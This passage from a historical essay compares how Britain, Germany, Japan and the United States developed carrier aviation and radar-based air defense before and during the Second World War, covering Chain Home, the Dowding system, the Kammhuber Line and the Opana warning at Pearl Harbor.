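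Control of naval aircraft explains the size of British air groups less well. The US Navy fully controlled the Langley, but until late 1925 the ship had never had more than six aircraft in the air at once, about the same as the British carrier Eagle. The Americans pulled ahead only when Reeves began parking aircraft on the deck. Japan's navy also owned its aircraft but never adopted the American deck park, and on the eve of the war a typical Japanese carrier had 63 aircraft to an American carrier's 72. British hangars were small largely because the Royal Navy chose to armor its carriers. The RAF's opposition to larger air groups may still have mattered, since a British officer who tried to follow Reeves's example would have had trouble getting the extra aircraft.

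The same goes for some early mistakes in ship design. In 1920 British designers gave their next carriers a second, shorter flight deck at the front so that two groups of aircraft could take off at once, but it worked badly. Wildenberg thinks British advisers passed the idea to Japan, which built its first two large carriers with several decks and had to rebuild them in the 1930s. The Americans had stopped exchanging information with the British by then and missed the idea, partly by luck.

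If the Royal Navy had kept its airmen in 1918, it would probably have entered the Second World War with better aircraft and a few admirals who knew how to use them. But it would still have had old ships, a tight budget and the need to fight close to enemy airfields, so its carriers would probably still have held fewer aircraft than American ones. Three navies are too few to separate the effects of these causes, particularly since Britain differed from the other two in all of them.

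Britain's record after 1945 gives the control argument some further support. The Royal Navy, again in control of its own aviation, was the first to develop the angled flight deck, the steam catapult and the optical landing aid, which made it practical to fly jets from carriers. The US Navy, which had more money and many more carriers, copied all three.

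## From invention to working system: Chain Home and British air defense

The RAF gave the navy poor aircraft, but it did very well with radar. In 1935, British scientists took only a few months to build a device that could detect aircraft. Integrating it into an air defense system was harder. An operator on the Suffolk coast might know that bombers were coming, but a fighter pilot in Kent needed a course and an altitude within minutes.

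### The missing minutes

Under the British plan of 1923, most fighters would wait on the ground and then meet the bombers in a zone that began 35 miles inland. According to Alexander, the planners derived that distance from the time a fighter needed to take off and climb to 14,000 feet, where they expected the bombers to be. A bomber flying at 100 miles per hour takes 21 minutes to cover 35 miles, but one flying at 240 miles per hour, roughly the speed of German bombers in 1940, takes less than nine minutes.

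Fighters had improved too. The Sopwith Snipe of 1918 took over ten minutes to reach 10,000 feet, whereas the Hawker Fury of 1931 reached 20,000 feet in under eight. But observers still needed time to report a raid, and pilots to start their engines. The RAF could not move the fighters' zone toward the coast unless it could detect bombers while they were still over the sea, and its giant sound detectors could not do this reliably. Fighters that patrolled all day would have been ready in time, but constant patrols would have required far more aircraft.

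In late 1934 the Air Ministry approved a Committee for the Scientific Survey of Air Defence. The Tizard Committee, as it was usually called after its chairman, the scientist Henry Tizard, first met on 28 January 1935. One question was whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft or kill its pilot. Watson-Watt gave the calculation to Wilkins, who found that such a "death ray" would need far more power than anyone could generate. The two men proposed using radio to detect aircraft instead. Dowding, then in charge of the RAF's research, wanted a demonstration before he paid for anything.

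On 26 February 1935 Watson-Watt and Wilkins set up a receiver near the BBC's shortwave transmitter at Daventry, in the English Midlands, and watched its screen as a bomber flew past. The signal rose and fell as waves reflected from the aircraft moved in and out of step with waves straight from the transmitter. The Royal Society's *Tracking radar* (2019) calls this the first successful test of radar in Britain. It proved rather little, because the BBC transmitted continuously and the two men could not measure distance without separate pulses whose echoes they could time. The result still persuaded Dowding to release the money.

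### Crude equipment that could be ready soon

Watson-Watt later described his policy as giving the air force the third-best equipment, because the second-best would come too late and the best would never come. One example is Chain Home, the RAF's name for the coastal stations his team designed. The stations used wavelengths of about 5 to 15 meters because engineers already knew how to generate strong signals in that range. A narrow beam at those wavelengths would have required an enormous aerial, so each station transmitted across an arc of about 150 degrees from fixed masts. The operator estimated an aircraft's bearing by comparing the strength of its echo in receiving aerials that faced different ways.

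The range was usually right to within a mile, but the bearing could be wrong by as much as 12 degrees. At 60 miles, that error puts the plotted position almost 13 miles to one side of the aircraft. Using the ranges from two stations, without the bearings, could give a much more accurate position. Each range puts the aircraft on a circle around the station, and the two circles cross at only one point over the sea.

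According to Purbeck Radar, the plan was to build one full-scale station first, then, if it worked, a group covering the Thames Estuary, and finally a chain along the south and east coasts. The Air Ministry authorized five stations, and the one at Bawdsey, on the Suffolk coast, was working by August 1936. Building in stages was sensible because a failure at Bawdsey would have wasted one station rather than twenty.

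Chain Home could detect high-flying aircraft about 100 miles away in good conditions, although in the summer of 1939 Dowding was still counting on only 60 miles. The rest of the air defenses partly compensated for most of its other weaknesses.

| Weakness of Chain Home | What the RAF relied on instead |
|---|---|
| Missed aircraft below about 1,000 feet | Chain Home Low, a second set of stations with shorter wavelengths, from November 1939 |
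| Faced out to sea, so it lost raids at the coast | The Observer Corps, volunteers who tracked aircraft by eye and ear |
| Could not tell British aircraft from German ones | Radio fixes on British fighters, and later a transmitter that marked their echoes |
| Often wrong about height, and about numbers above three | Comparison of several stations, then observers' reports |

These remedies worked imperfectly. The RAF Museum's *RADAR* notes that wrong heights and numbers sometimes put British pilots in dangerous situations. As late as March 1940, Dowding called radar "very capricious and unreliable, but it is better than nothing".

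### Interception trials without radar

Tizard worried early on whether fighters could use the warning. In July 1936 he asked the Air Ministry for trials at Biggin Hill, a fighter station south of London. He wanted to know how long an interception would take if controllers learned a bomber's approximate position when it was ten minutes from the coast.

Campbell's *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'* gives the results of the trials, which began that August. At first the bombers flew a straight course at an agreed height from a known starting point, and the fighters intercepted them on 26 of 28 runs. Then the bombers began to change course at will, and later their height and speed as well. Controllers had to keep working out new courses for the fighters, and some interceptions failed. By April 1937, controllers could bring the fighters within three miles of a bomber that was changing course,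 height and speed in 17 of 20 experiments.

Officers first tried to calculate each interception with instruments, until the station commander, Wing Commander Grenfell, found that he could do it by eye. Tizard supplied a simple rule, in which the controller imagined a line between the fighters and the bombers and noted the angle between that line and the bombers' course. If the fighters flew at the same angle from their end, the two tracks formed a triangle with two equal sides, and aircraft of equal speed would reach the point where the tracks met at the same time. Faster fighters would arrive early and could wait. When the bombers turned, the controller drew a new line and set a new course for the fighters.

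Nobody used radar in these experiments up to April 1937. Controllers received the kind of information that Tizard expected radar to provide, so the RAF could work on interception while the engineers were still working on the stations. The trials also showed that a controller had to know where his own fighters were. Radar could not provide this, so he needed ground stations that could take bearings on the fighters' radio signals. Pilots liked the arrangement because a controller who knew their position could also guide them home in bad weather.

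The figures need some caution. Seventeen successes in twenty attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 62 to 97 percent. The controllers had one target and fairly good information about it, whereas in a war they would face many raids and contradictory reports. Attempts to practice against several formations in early 1937 went badly, partly because the aircraft standing in for bombers were too slow. Bringing a fighter within three miles of its target was enough only if the pilot could see that far.

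### What the exercises found wrong

In 1936 the first attempt to show that radar could guide fighters was almost a disaster, according to IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015). On one occasion Dowding was watching the screen for signs of the attackers when he heard them pass overhead.

As more stations opened, the controllers had too much information. Each station had its own errors, so two stations would report the same raid in different places. Derek Wood, a historian of the Battle of Britain, compares the early plots to a spider's web in a talk published in *The Battle Re-Thought* (Probert and Cox 1991). Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* describes how a group at Bawdsey worked on this problem with the RAF from 1937. Their solution was the filter room, where staff compared the raw reports and decided which belonged to the same aircraft.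 An early device for passing on the radar results broke down so often that the operators went back to the telephone.

Friendly and enemy aircraft produced the same echo, a problem that still worried Dowding and Tizard at a conference in the summer of 1939. German and French broadcasting stations also interfered with the radios during every exercise, though controllers could avoid some of the interference by changing frequency. The air defense exercises of 1938 were unsuccessful. Those of August 1939 went much better, and Dowding reported that the defenders had easily tracked and intercepted daylight raids.

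### One raid through the system

By 1940 the whole network, which historians now call the Dowding system, covered most of the country. Wood follows a typical daylight raid through it:

1. A Chain Home station picks up aircraft climbing and assembling over France. The operator reads off their range, bearing and height and telephones them to Fighter Command's headquarters at Bentley Priory, northwest of London.
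2. In the filter room there, plotters put counters on a large gridded map. Filterers cancel obvious errors, straighten the zigzags and give the raid a number that it keeps for the rest of its flight.
3. Staff pass the cleaned-up track to the operations room in the same building and at the same time to the fighter groups, each responsible for one part of the country. The groups pass it on to their sectors, which run the airfields.
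4. The group controller chooses which sectors will send up squadrons.
5. The sector controller gives the pilots courses and heights by radio. Once their leader sees the enemy, he takes over, and the controller resumes command when the fighters turn for home.
6. When the raid crosses the coast, the observers take over the tracking, and the sector controller can listen in on their reports.

Every headquarters used the same map grid and raid numbers, and the staff had practiced the routine until it was automatic. People at each level passed on only what the next level needed, so a pilot received a few words, such as a heading and a height, and never heard about the contradictory plots. The system could also keep working after damage. After German bombers hit the radar station at Poling, the RAF had a mobile set working in nearby woods within about a day and a half. German signals officers heard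 transmissions again and believed the network was intact.

### The time budget

Suppose a raid approaches at 240 miles per hour, or four miles a minute. Campbell reports that a plot took 90 seconds to get from the radar operator to the group and sector plotting tables. The other times in the table are assumptions, but not unusual for a squadron waiting on the ground.

| Step | Minutes | Miles the raid covers |
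|---|---|---|
| The plot reaches the tables | 1.5 | 6 |
| Controllers watch the track and choose squadrons | 3.5 | 14 |
| Pilots take off | 3 | 12 |
| Fighters climb to 18,000 feet | 12 | 48 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

The bombers fly 80 miles between the first report and the moment the fighters reach height. If a station detects the raid 100 miles from the coast, the fighters are ready while the bombers are still 20 miles out to sea, but if it detects them at 60 miles, the bombers are already 20 miles inland. Without radar, the first report comes from an observer on the coast. On a route where London is 50 miles from the coast, the bombers then reach the city more than seven minutes before the fighters are ready.

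A delay of five minutes uses up the whole margin in the best of these cases. If the fighters still try to meet the raid at the original place, they arrive 7,500 feet too low, with the German escorts above them. Even the normal delay of 90 seconds put each plot six miles behind the raid, twice the distance that counted as a success at Biggin Hill. Controllers therefore had to send fighters to where the bombers would be, which worked only if the bombers kept to their course.

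The Channel is about 21 miles wide at its narrowest, and a bomber could cross it there in just over five minutes. The RAF therefore depended on detecting raids while they assembled over France. Large German formations took a long time to assemble, which helped the RAF considerably.

### Why the system failed at night

In February 1936, Watson-Watt told the Tizard Committee that success against daylight raids would drive an enemy to attack at night or through cloud. That year, his team began work on a radar small enough for a fighter. Yet when the Germans turned to night bombing in September 1940, they flew an estimated 6,135 sorties in a month, and British fighters destroyed only four bombers. During the raid on Coventry on the night of 14 November, which killed about 554 people, Fighter Command flew 125 sorties and shot down no German aircraft.

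By day, a pilot within three miles of a bomber formation could usually find it himself. At night he needed the radar in his own aircraft, but echoes from the ground hid anything farther away than his height above the ground. Sholto Douglas, Dowding's successor, gave the radar's greatest range as about three and a half miles in his wartime report in The London Gazette. A controller therefore had to bring the fighter within three miles of the bomber and to about the same height. Over land he relied on observers' reports, which were not precise enough in the dark.

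The components for radar-guided night interception existed in 1940. A Blenheim with radar shot down a German bomber on the night of 22–23 July. But the radar sets were sensitive to damp, the Beaufighter, a better aircraft, had its own problems, and few crews had trained for radar interception. In December, Tizard attributed the poor results to "lack of training, maintenance and good engineering, not to lack of science". The solution, in 1941, was a new ground radar that showed the bomber and the fighter on the same equipment, so the controller no longer had to combine two inaccurate positions.

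The RAF might have solved this sooner if officers had been less reluctant to try night interceptions in 1937. Dowding suggested a limited number of trials but wanted to keep night work separate from the daylight experiments. Putting daylight first is easy to defend, because the RAF had barely enough time to prepare for either.

Senior officers also blamed Dowding's central filter room for wasting time and wanted each group to filter its own reports. Dowding answered that this would not help at night until controllers could identify their own aircraft. Combining filtering and operations on one table, as the Air Staff hoped to do, would have required a table of 50 by 60 feet. Douglas had been among the critics. After he replaced Dowding in November 1940 he had second thoughts, and in May 1941 he wrote that the central system worked quite well. (His later report in The London Gazette has the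 filter room splitting up from the end of 1940, so either the change took months or one of the dates is wrong.)

### Radar, telephones, old habits and Dowding

The daylight victory depended on both radar and the telephones, so it makes little sense to give either a percentage of the credit. Radar provided perhaps 15 to 25 minutes of warning, without which even the best telephone network could not have put fighters above the bombers in time. The controllers also needed the telephones and the filter room, or they would have spent those minutes arguing over contradictory plots.

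Radar Pages estimates that radar at least tripled the strength of the fighter force by making standing patrols unnecessary. A factor of three is plausible, because for every squadron on patrol, another is refueling and a third is flying out or back. But the RAF had kept most of its fighters on the ground since the 1920s, so the estimate compares radar with a method the RAF had largely avoided. Without radar, however, faster bombers might have forced it to start patrolling.

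The earlier practice saved a lot of time. Edward Ashmore, who had defended London in 1917–18, already had gridded maps, standard counters and a fixed reporting routine. The historian David Zimmerman, in *Information and the Air Defence Revolution, 1917–40* (2007), treats turning bad data into useful orders as the real achievement and traces it to that war. Alexander also mentions a warrant officer, R. M. Woodley, who had run the fighters' operations room since at least 1931 and helped a scientist design the radar procedures in 1937. A country starting with only radar would have had to find and train many such people in the same five years.

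Dowding's share of the credit is harder to settle. Wood credits him with creating the system, and he did pay for the first radar work, understand the equipment and defend the filter room when fashionable opinion was against it. Campbell objects that other officers have received too little credit. She is Douglas's daughter and biographer, so she is not neutral, but her documents support her on the Biggin Hill trials, which Tizard proposed and the Air Ministry arranged while Dowding complained that he was being left out. Dowding was probably unusual in having managed both the research and the fighters, but much of the system would have existed under another competent commander.

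Politicians also mattered, including Inskip, who protected the fighter program in 1937. Agenda Bookshop's description of *Britain's Shield*, Zimmerman's book on the subject, credits a small group of scientists, engineers, airmen and politicians, but calls Churchill's influence counterproductive more often than not. This fits Campbell's account, in which Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, pressed for aerial mines and disrupted the Tizard Committee's work on radar.

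The system brought fighters to the right place, but they still had to win there, and it is unclear how comfortably they did. Ferris calls the battle a walk-over, which is hard to square with Dowding's official report in The London Gazette (1946), where he called the situation "critical in the extreme". Dowding wrote that most squadrons had sunk to the level of training units that could fight only unescorted bombers. He had lost his command by the time he wrote this and may have wanted to show how hard the job had been, but the hasty transfer of pilots from bombers and naval aircraft supports his account.

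Adolf Galland, a leading German fighter pilot, called the British network "a very bitter surprise" after the war. He was praising the organization as much as the radar, though defeated commanders often blame the enemy's technology.

### A threat that was easy to specify

British planners had an unusually clear problem. They knew that London would be the main target and roughly where the bombers would come from. They could state what they needed in minutes of warning, and they could test a solution on any clear day by sending up a bomber. The results at Biggin Hill were hard to explain away because the test was whether a fighter got within three miles of the bomber, whereas umpires in the tank exercises of the 1920s had to guess what an anti-tank gun would have done.

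The threat still differed in detail from what the planners had assumed in 1935, which was that France would be an ally and that German aircraft would fly over or from the Low Countries. Five years later the Germans had airfields all along the French coast. According to the RAF's official history, on ibiblio, only one fighter squadron was based west of Middle Wallop, in Hampshire, at the beginning of June 1940. Two months later the area had seven, along with new radar stations and observer posts. The basic problem was still having only minutes to respond to a raid, so the RAF could extend the same solution to another coast.

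However, the solution depended on the enemy attacking by day. The historian John Terraine, also in Probert and Cox, points out that German single-engined fighters could escort bombers over southeast England only because Germany had captured airfields near Calais. Without those airfields, he thinks, the bombers would probably have switched to night attacks at once, and Britain would have had to rely from the start on its night defenses, which didn't work. In the same volume, the German historian Horst Boog shows that the German air force also improvised its offensive in the seven weeks after the fall of France. By then the British had been refining their defenses for four years.

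The RAF did not do as well when the future was harder to predict. *Invented and predicted futures*, a King's College London paper, contrasts the air defense work of the 1920s and 1930s with that of the late 1950s and early 1960s, when mistaken and optimistic assumptions about the future weakened Britain's defenses. In 1957 the British government decided that missiles would soon replace most manned fighters, and it canceled nearly all the new fighters in development.

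## Technical ability without a use for it: radar in Germany, Japan and the United States

When the Second World War began in September 1939, Germany's best radars were more precise than Britain's, but only Britain could regularly turn radar reports into interceptions. The usual explanation is that Britain had a greater demand for radar. A force has a demand for a device if its war plans contain a problem the device would solve. Britain had to keep bombers away from London, whereas Germany expected to do most of the bombing.

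Anyone can say afterward that a service that ignored radar must not have needed it, so a fair test has to infer demand from the service's plans instead of its purchases. If demand explains adoption, a service should use radar for the tasks in its plans and neglect it for other tasks, even if the same engineers offer it for both. Its interest should also rise soon after its plans change to include tasks that radar could help with.

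There are at least four competing explanations. A country's science may be too weak to produce good sets, or secrecy may hide them from the people who could use them. Rival services may waste effort by working separately. A government that expects a short war may cut any work that would take years to produce results. The last overlaps with weak demand as an explanation, since a country that expects to win quickly also has less reason to fear bombers.

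### Seetakt, Freya and Würzburg

In 1933 Rudolf Kühnhold of the German navy's signals research division began trying to locate ships with very short radio waves. The following year he asked the electronics company Telefunken to help. Wilhelm Runge, who ran its radio receiver laboratory, thought the idea utopian and refused, so Kühnhold set up his own firm, GEMA. In April 1936 the navy decided to put GEMA's Seetakt radar on all its cruisers and battleships. GEMA also developed an air-warning radar, later called Freya. By 1938 Runge had changed his mind and was working on what became the Würzburg, a radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns.

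The table compares these sets with Britain's Chain Home. The figures are approximate, and later versions did better.

| Radar | Wavelength | Range | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain Home | 5–15 m | 100 miles | Range within a mile, bearing up to 12 degrees off |
| Freya | 2.4 m | 75 miles | Better bearings than Chain Home, but no height |
| Seetakt | 0.8 m | 9–12 miles against a large warship | Range within 50 meters, bearing within 3 degrees |
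| Würzburg | 0.5 m | 18 miles | Range, bearing and height, all good enough to aim guns |

The Germans owed much of this precision to shorter wavelengths. The width of a radar beam depends roughly on the wavelength and the width of the aerial:

beam width in degrees ≈ 57 × wavelength / aerial width

A beam 10 degrees wide needs an aerial about 57 meters across at a wavelength of 10 meters, but less than 3 meters across at the Würzburg's wavelength. Chain Home had a longer range, which mattered more for early warning.

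Weak science is therefore a poor explanation for Germany's limited use of radar. *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* also rejects the claim that Germany learned of radar's military value only after 1940, from British equipment. German engineers had started with the centimeter wavelengths that later made Allied radar so good. But they could not generate enough power and were short of technical staff, and in January 1939 officials told them to concentrate on longer waves.

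That decision resembled Watson-Watt's policy of choosing equipment that would be ready in time, though it looks bad in hindsight. The British had no powerful centimeter-wave transmitter either until February 1940, when two physicists in Birmingham built an improved magnetron, a tube that generates very short waves. The Germans' mistake was to become complacent afterward. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* describes them as confident of their lead, while the British assumed that German scientists would soon think of anything British scientists had.

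### Testing Beyerchen's argument

The argument about demand usually starts from Beyerchen's chapter *From radio to radar*, in the Murray and Millett volume, though he writes about laymen's imagination rather than war plans. *Technological Innovation*, which draws heavily on the chapter, adds that Germany put more effort into radio than into radar because its aims were offensive and radio could coordinate an attack.

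The German navy provides the best evidence for this. GEMA supplied it with one radar for finding ships and another for finding aircraft, so science, secrecy and rivalry between services were the same for both. The navy planned to send fast warships against British merchant shipping. These raiders had to find targets and avoid strong escorts, because even slight damage could end a cruise, and the navy equipped them with Seetakt, the ship-finding radar. When the set on the Graf Spee failed in October 1939, her captain ordered the chief radio mate to drop everything else until it worked, which took a week. But the navy used its air-warning radar only to protect bases on land and never put it on warships such as the Bismarck.

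Runge is harder to fit into Beyerchen's account. He was one of the best radio engineers in Germany, yet he failed to see a use for radar when a naval research office was already asking for it. He may have been right about how much work remained and wrong only about whether it was worth doing. Either way, the laymen's lack of imagination was not the only obstacle.

The German air force raises a bigger difficulty, because the navy kept its air-warning radar secret from the other services until a demonstration in July 1938. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, was furious that nobody had told him. The navy replied that the radar was a naval weapon and that the air force could invent its own. Göring ordered some sets anyway, and the navy later tried to stop the air force from buying from GEMA.

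The air force probably saw a use for air warning, since its chief, Göring, was so angry and it ordered the sets. Secrecy and rivalry therefore explain part of the delay. GEMA's engineers had detected an aircraft 28 kilometers away in February 1936, two and a half years before Göring saw the radar. The British also kept radar secret, but they told the people who would have to use it, and the RAF ran its interception trials at Biggin Hill during those two and a half years.

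Secrecy cannot explain what the German air force did after 1938. By the autumn of 1939 it was building a line of eight Freya stations, supplemented by three naval gunnery radars, to give warning at about 60 miles. Its officers treated the sets as a way to need fewer ground observers and connected them to the observers' existing telephone network, which was too slow. Each air district defended its own targets, and there was no central filter room to compare the reports. The air force had evidently not imagined using radar to direct fighters better.

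### The Heligoland Bight, 18 December 1939

Britain sent 24 Wellington bombers in daylight on 18 December 1939 to attack German warships near Wilhelmshaven, on the North Sea coast. Two turned back. The sky was perfectly clear.

Lieutenant Hermann Diehl was demonstrating a Freya radar to a visiting naval officer on the island of Wangerooge when he picked up the British bombers. He telephoned the fighter headquarters at Jever, where the staff told him that the navy's radar had found nothing and that it was ridiculous to think the British would come in such weather. Diehl then tried a fighter commander, who did not believe him either. About 20 minutes later the naval radars found the bombers too, but the fighters took off only after observers on the ground confirmed the report. The first combat began about an hour after Diehl's first call.

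A British squadron waiting on the ground needed roughly a third of that time to reach fighting height after a first plot. Still, the Germans shot down 12 of the 22 bombers, most of them on their way out. The bombers had spent a long time within reach of the fighters without an escort, and their gunners could not cover attacks from the side.

*Technological Innovation* reports that by this date the Germans were ready to act on a Freya warning, unlike on 4 September, when most of their fighters had taken off too late. Diehl's account suggests that they were not ready. The fighter commander, who credited the naval radar with raising the alarm, partly contradicted Diehl, but in both accounts the warning came long before the response.

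After the German victory, the RAF soon gave up most daylight raids on Germany and turned to night bombing, while the German air force concluded that Germany was fairly safe. The German army had studied its own mistakes after beating Poland that autumn. There is little evidence that the air force investigated the lost hour as carefully, although Schumacher, who commanded the fighters, wrote a useful report on the weaknesses of British bombers.

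### The Kammhuber Line

By the middle of 1940 British bombers were coming at night, and Josef Kammhuber took charge of the German night fighters. He eventually divided the approaches to Germany into a long belt of boxes, which the British called the Kammhuber Line. Once the system matured, each box had a Freya radar for early warning, one Würzburg radar to track a bomber, and another to track the German fighter. A ground controller watched both tracks and guided the pilot toward the bomber. The British solved the same problem of guiding fighters to bombers at night in 1941.

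Germany's system for guiding fighters by radar took a long time to build. The air force began using the Würzburg radar to guide fighters in early 1941, but it also needed the sets for anti-aircraft guns, and by the spring of 1942 only a third of the guns had one. Kammhuber asked Telefunken for a radar that fighters could carry. Runge proposed a wavelength of 20 centimeters, but officials told him to use the familiar 50 because there was no time to experiment. The first fighters with the resulting set began operating in February 1942. Its range was short, many sets went back to the factory, and pilots complained that the aerials slowed their aircraft.

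Each box could also handle only one interception at a time. Suppose an interception takes ten minutes. If 600 bombers cross ten boxes over four hours, the controllers can attempt 240 interceptions, but only 27 if the same bombers cross three boxes in 90 minutes. This is why the British sent their bombers through in a dense stream from May 1942.

Outside the boxes, the lack of a filter room caused worse trouble. A controller would send fighters toward the bombers' expected track, observers on the ground would report the fighters' engine noise, and he would send more fighters to investigate. The Germans then shot at one another in the dark. A single headquarters in Berlin took control of the warning system, the guns and the fighter divisions only in February 1944.

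### When German neglect stopped being reasonable

A country that wins its wars quickly can defend its cities by capturing the enemy's airfields. Germany did roughly this in 1939 and 1940, and few bombers reached Germany by day. Building up fighters and radar stations at home would have taken money and trained people from the forces that were winning. If German leaders were planning short offensive wars, it made sense to neglect air defense.

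If Frieser is right about the "blitzkrieg", Germany had no plan for a short war. The air force's preference for attack would then explain the neglect of radar better than short-war planning does, since that preference could have persisted even in preparations for a long war.

A control system was also a cheap hedge, because the air force already had radars, fighters and telephones, and a few exercises like those at Biggin Hill would have cost little compared with a squadron of bombers. Putting bombers first was reasonable in 1939, but the air force should not have ignored the hour's delay at the Heligoland Bight, which it could have reduced without giving up anything important.

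The case for putting air defense second weakened in the autumn of 1940. Britain had not surrendered, it was bombing Germany at night, and German pilots had just fought against a good control system. Germany should then have begun preparing for a long air war at home, and the slow work on Kammhuber's line suggests that some officers knew it. By December 1941 the attack on the Soviet Union had stalled and Germany was also at war with the United States. Continuing to put air defense second was now harmful conservatism, although the eastern front was taking aircraft that the air force could not easily spare.

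### What Japan neglected

Japanese engineers also made early advances. In 1926 Hidetsugu Yagi, a professor at Tohoku Imperial University, introduced a directional aerial made of parallel rods, a design still used on roofs to receive television. His colleague Kinjiro Okabe did important work on the magnetron in the same decade. In 1939 the Japanese navy detected ships in Tokyo Bay at a range of up to 5 kilometers using 10-centimeter waves, in the wavelength range that German engineers had just abandoned.

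The best-known story of Japanese neglect, that Japan learned from its enemies what the Yagi aerial could do for radar, is basically documented. *Technological Innovation* dates the discovery to July 1942, when the Japanese captured a British searchlight radar in Singapore. Singapore had surrendered in February, so July may be when engineers understood the captured set. A popular detail, that interrogators had to ask a British prisoner what the word "Yagi" meant, is harder to confirm.

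The Japanese military had some interest in radar before the war. In 1941 the army ran a chain of 120 sets along the Sea of Japan to warn of Soviet bombers, which it feared. But the sets transmitted continuously at only three watts, and they located aircraft so poorly that the army stopped developing them. The army had turned to pulsed radar, which Britain and Germany had been using for years, after a mission to Germany reported on it. Weak science explains more of Japan's difficulties with radar than of Germany's. By one estimate, Japan had only 5 to 10 percent of the researchers that the Americans considered necessary for a full radar program.

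The Japanese navy fits the argument from demand better. It trained hard for night battles and had excellent optical instruments, and its officers worried that radar transmissions would reveal their ships. Their preference for optics over radar had some basis, because in several early night battles Japanese lookouts spotted American ships before American radar detected the Japanese ones.

The Japanese navy changed its mind about radar after Cape Matapan in March 1941, when British ships used it to surprise an Italian squadron at night. The navy gave radar too much credit because it did not know that codebreakers had warned the British that the Italians were coming. In August it ordered a crash program, but when it attacked Pearl Harbor it still had no radar for aircraft, and none that ships could use to search the sea or aim their guns. Its first sets at sea were on the battleships Ise and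 Hyuga in mid-1942, and its carriers at Midway that June had none.

Radar might not have helped the Japanese carriers much. The historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully point out that the carriers had no central place to coordinate air defense, and that their fighters had bad radios that shared a single frequency.

The Japanese army and navy also worked separately on radar, and manufacturers had to keep a different section for each. Civilian scientists could not board warships to see their own equipment in use. The rivalry wasted scarce engineers, but it cannot explain why neither service pushed harder before 1941. After the war, American investigators blamed the high command for failing to see radar's importance. Others have blamed a military culture that favored attack. The naval historians David Evans and Mark Peattie think this explanation may be right but cannot be demonstrated.

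### American radar at sea

The US Navy had a clear use for radar, since its carriers had to detect enemy aircraft before they could attack. Its laboratory had noticed in 1922 that objects disturbed radio waves, but the Navy Department doubted that this would work on moving vessels, which slowed the research. An experimental set in 1936 needed an aerial almost 250 feet long, so the engineers moved to a shorter wavelength of 1.5 meters to make the aerial small enough for a ship.

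In trials in January 1939, the new set detected aircraft up to 48 miles away and followed 14-inch shells in flight. Admiral Alfred Johnson, who had commanded the Navy's aircraft in the bombing trials of 1921, called it one of the most important military developments since radio. By December 1941 every American carrier had radar, and the Navy had approved rooms on the carriers for plotting radar contacts. In February 1942, radar let fighters from the Lexington meet Japanese bombers well away from the ship.

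Crews of surface ships took longer to learn to use radar. In five night battles off Guadalcanal between August and November 1942, the Americans had more and better radar than the Japanese but still suffered heavy losses. The Navy then introduced combat information centers, where officers combined radar data with information from every other source.

### Opana: a sensor without a warning system

The US Army also had good radar. It split the research among three branches until 1936, according to the U.S. Army's *Radar demonstration transforms the Army*, but by late 1939 its long-range set could detect aircraft more than 130 miles away. In 1941 the Army had at least five mobile versions of the set on Oahu, the Hawaiian island where Pearl Harbor is.

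On 7 December, Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were at the Opana station, on the northern tip of the island. They were due to switch off the radar at 7:00, but according to Microwave Journal they left it on because Elliott wanted more practice and their truck had not arrived. At 7:02 they saw an enormous echo from the first wave of Japanese aircraft, about 130 miles to the north.

At about 7:20 the station telephoned the information center at Fort Shafter. The only officer there was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot, who thought the aircraft were probably American. He told the operator not to worry about it and did not pass the report on to anyone else. The attack began 53 minutes after the first echo, at about 7:55.

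A warning system has to get what a sensor detects to somebody who can act on it in time. Most of the evidence for what the system lacked comes from Tyler's testimony in the Roberts Commission's *Congressional Investigation Pearl Harbor Attack* and the testimony of Kenneth Bergquist, the fighter command's operations officer, to the Army Pearl Harbor Board.

| What a warning system needs | Oahu on 7 December 1941 |
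|---|---|
| Continuous watch | The stations ran from 4 to 7 a.m., and their engines often broke down |
| Trained staff at the center | The plotters left at seven, no controller was on duty, and Tyler had served there once before |
| A way to recognize friendly aircraft | The Navy and the bomber command had sent no liaison officers |
| Fighters ready to take off | None were standing by |

Tyler had some reason to guess that the echo came from American bombers. On his way to work he had heard a radio station broadcasting at an hour that suggested bombers were flying in from the mainland, and some were due that morning. He testified that he "did not know what my duties were". A liaison officer might have told him that the echo was too large or in the wrong place, but he had nobody to ask.

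Bergquist had tried to fix some of this. At a meeting on 24 November, he and others verbally asked for round-the-clock operation and the missing liaison officers, but they got neither before the attack. He also thought a dispute over whether the Signal Corps or the airmen should run the stations had caused a delay of about a month. According to Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*, the National Park Service objected to permanent stations whose structures would spoil the view.

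Bergquist had a motive to blame others, since he had put Tyler on the roster without clear instructions. He said it was "in the back of my mind" that officers should call him if they got into trouble. But the duty hours and the empty posts support his main complaint, that higher headquarters did not understand air defense.

Even if Tyler had raised the alarm, the fighters probably could not have met the first wave, because the Army's state of alert did not allow a quick takeoff. But sailors and gunners would have had up to half an hour to man their guns and close watertight doors. The Army also had an example to follow. DeGering's *Radar Contact* records that it had an information center in Philadelphia in 1940 and held air defense exercises in New York State that year and in New York City in 1941.

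Hawaii is therefore evidence that demand is not a complete explanation. An air attack on Pearl Harbor was a known danger, and the Navy had practiced one in 1932. The Army bought suitable radars and put them in roughly the right places. But it did not give one commander the authority to staff the center and order fighters into the air, as the RAF had done before it had any radar. Demand explains fairly well which radars the German and Japanese navies wanted, but it explains much less well whether a force that had bought radar could use it.

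## How well intelligence services saw foreign innovation

At Fort Shafter, Lieutenant Tyler received a correct report and did nothing with it. Many American reports on the Japanese navy in the preceding years had also led to no action. For an armed force to learn from a rival's innovation, somebody has to collect the facts, headquarters has to believe them, and the force has to change something in response. More spies won't help if headquarters ignores the reports it already has, yet people use the term "intelligence failure" for a breakdown at any of these steps.

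Attachés, officers posted to embassies, did much of the collecting, mostly openly, by asking questions and visiting bases. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke, 2016) studies the American attachés in Tokyo. The naval attachés had no special training in spotting technical changes, and the US Army relied on an infantry or artillery officer to watch both of Japan's air services. This hardly mattered in the 1920s, because the Japanese navy answered letters and let visitors tour its factories, though it once wrote that the number of its reserve airmen was "difficult to express" in figures when it had none. Japan grew more secretive during the 1930s, especially after its war with China began in 1937.

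### Mahnken's nine cases

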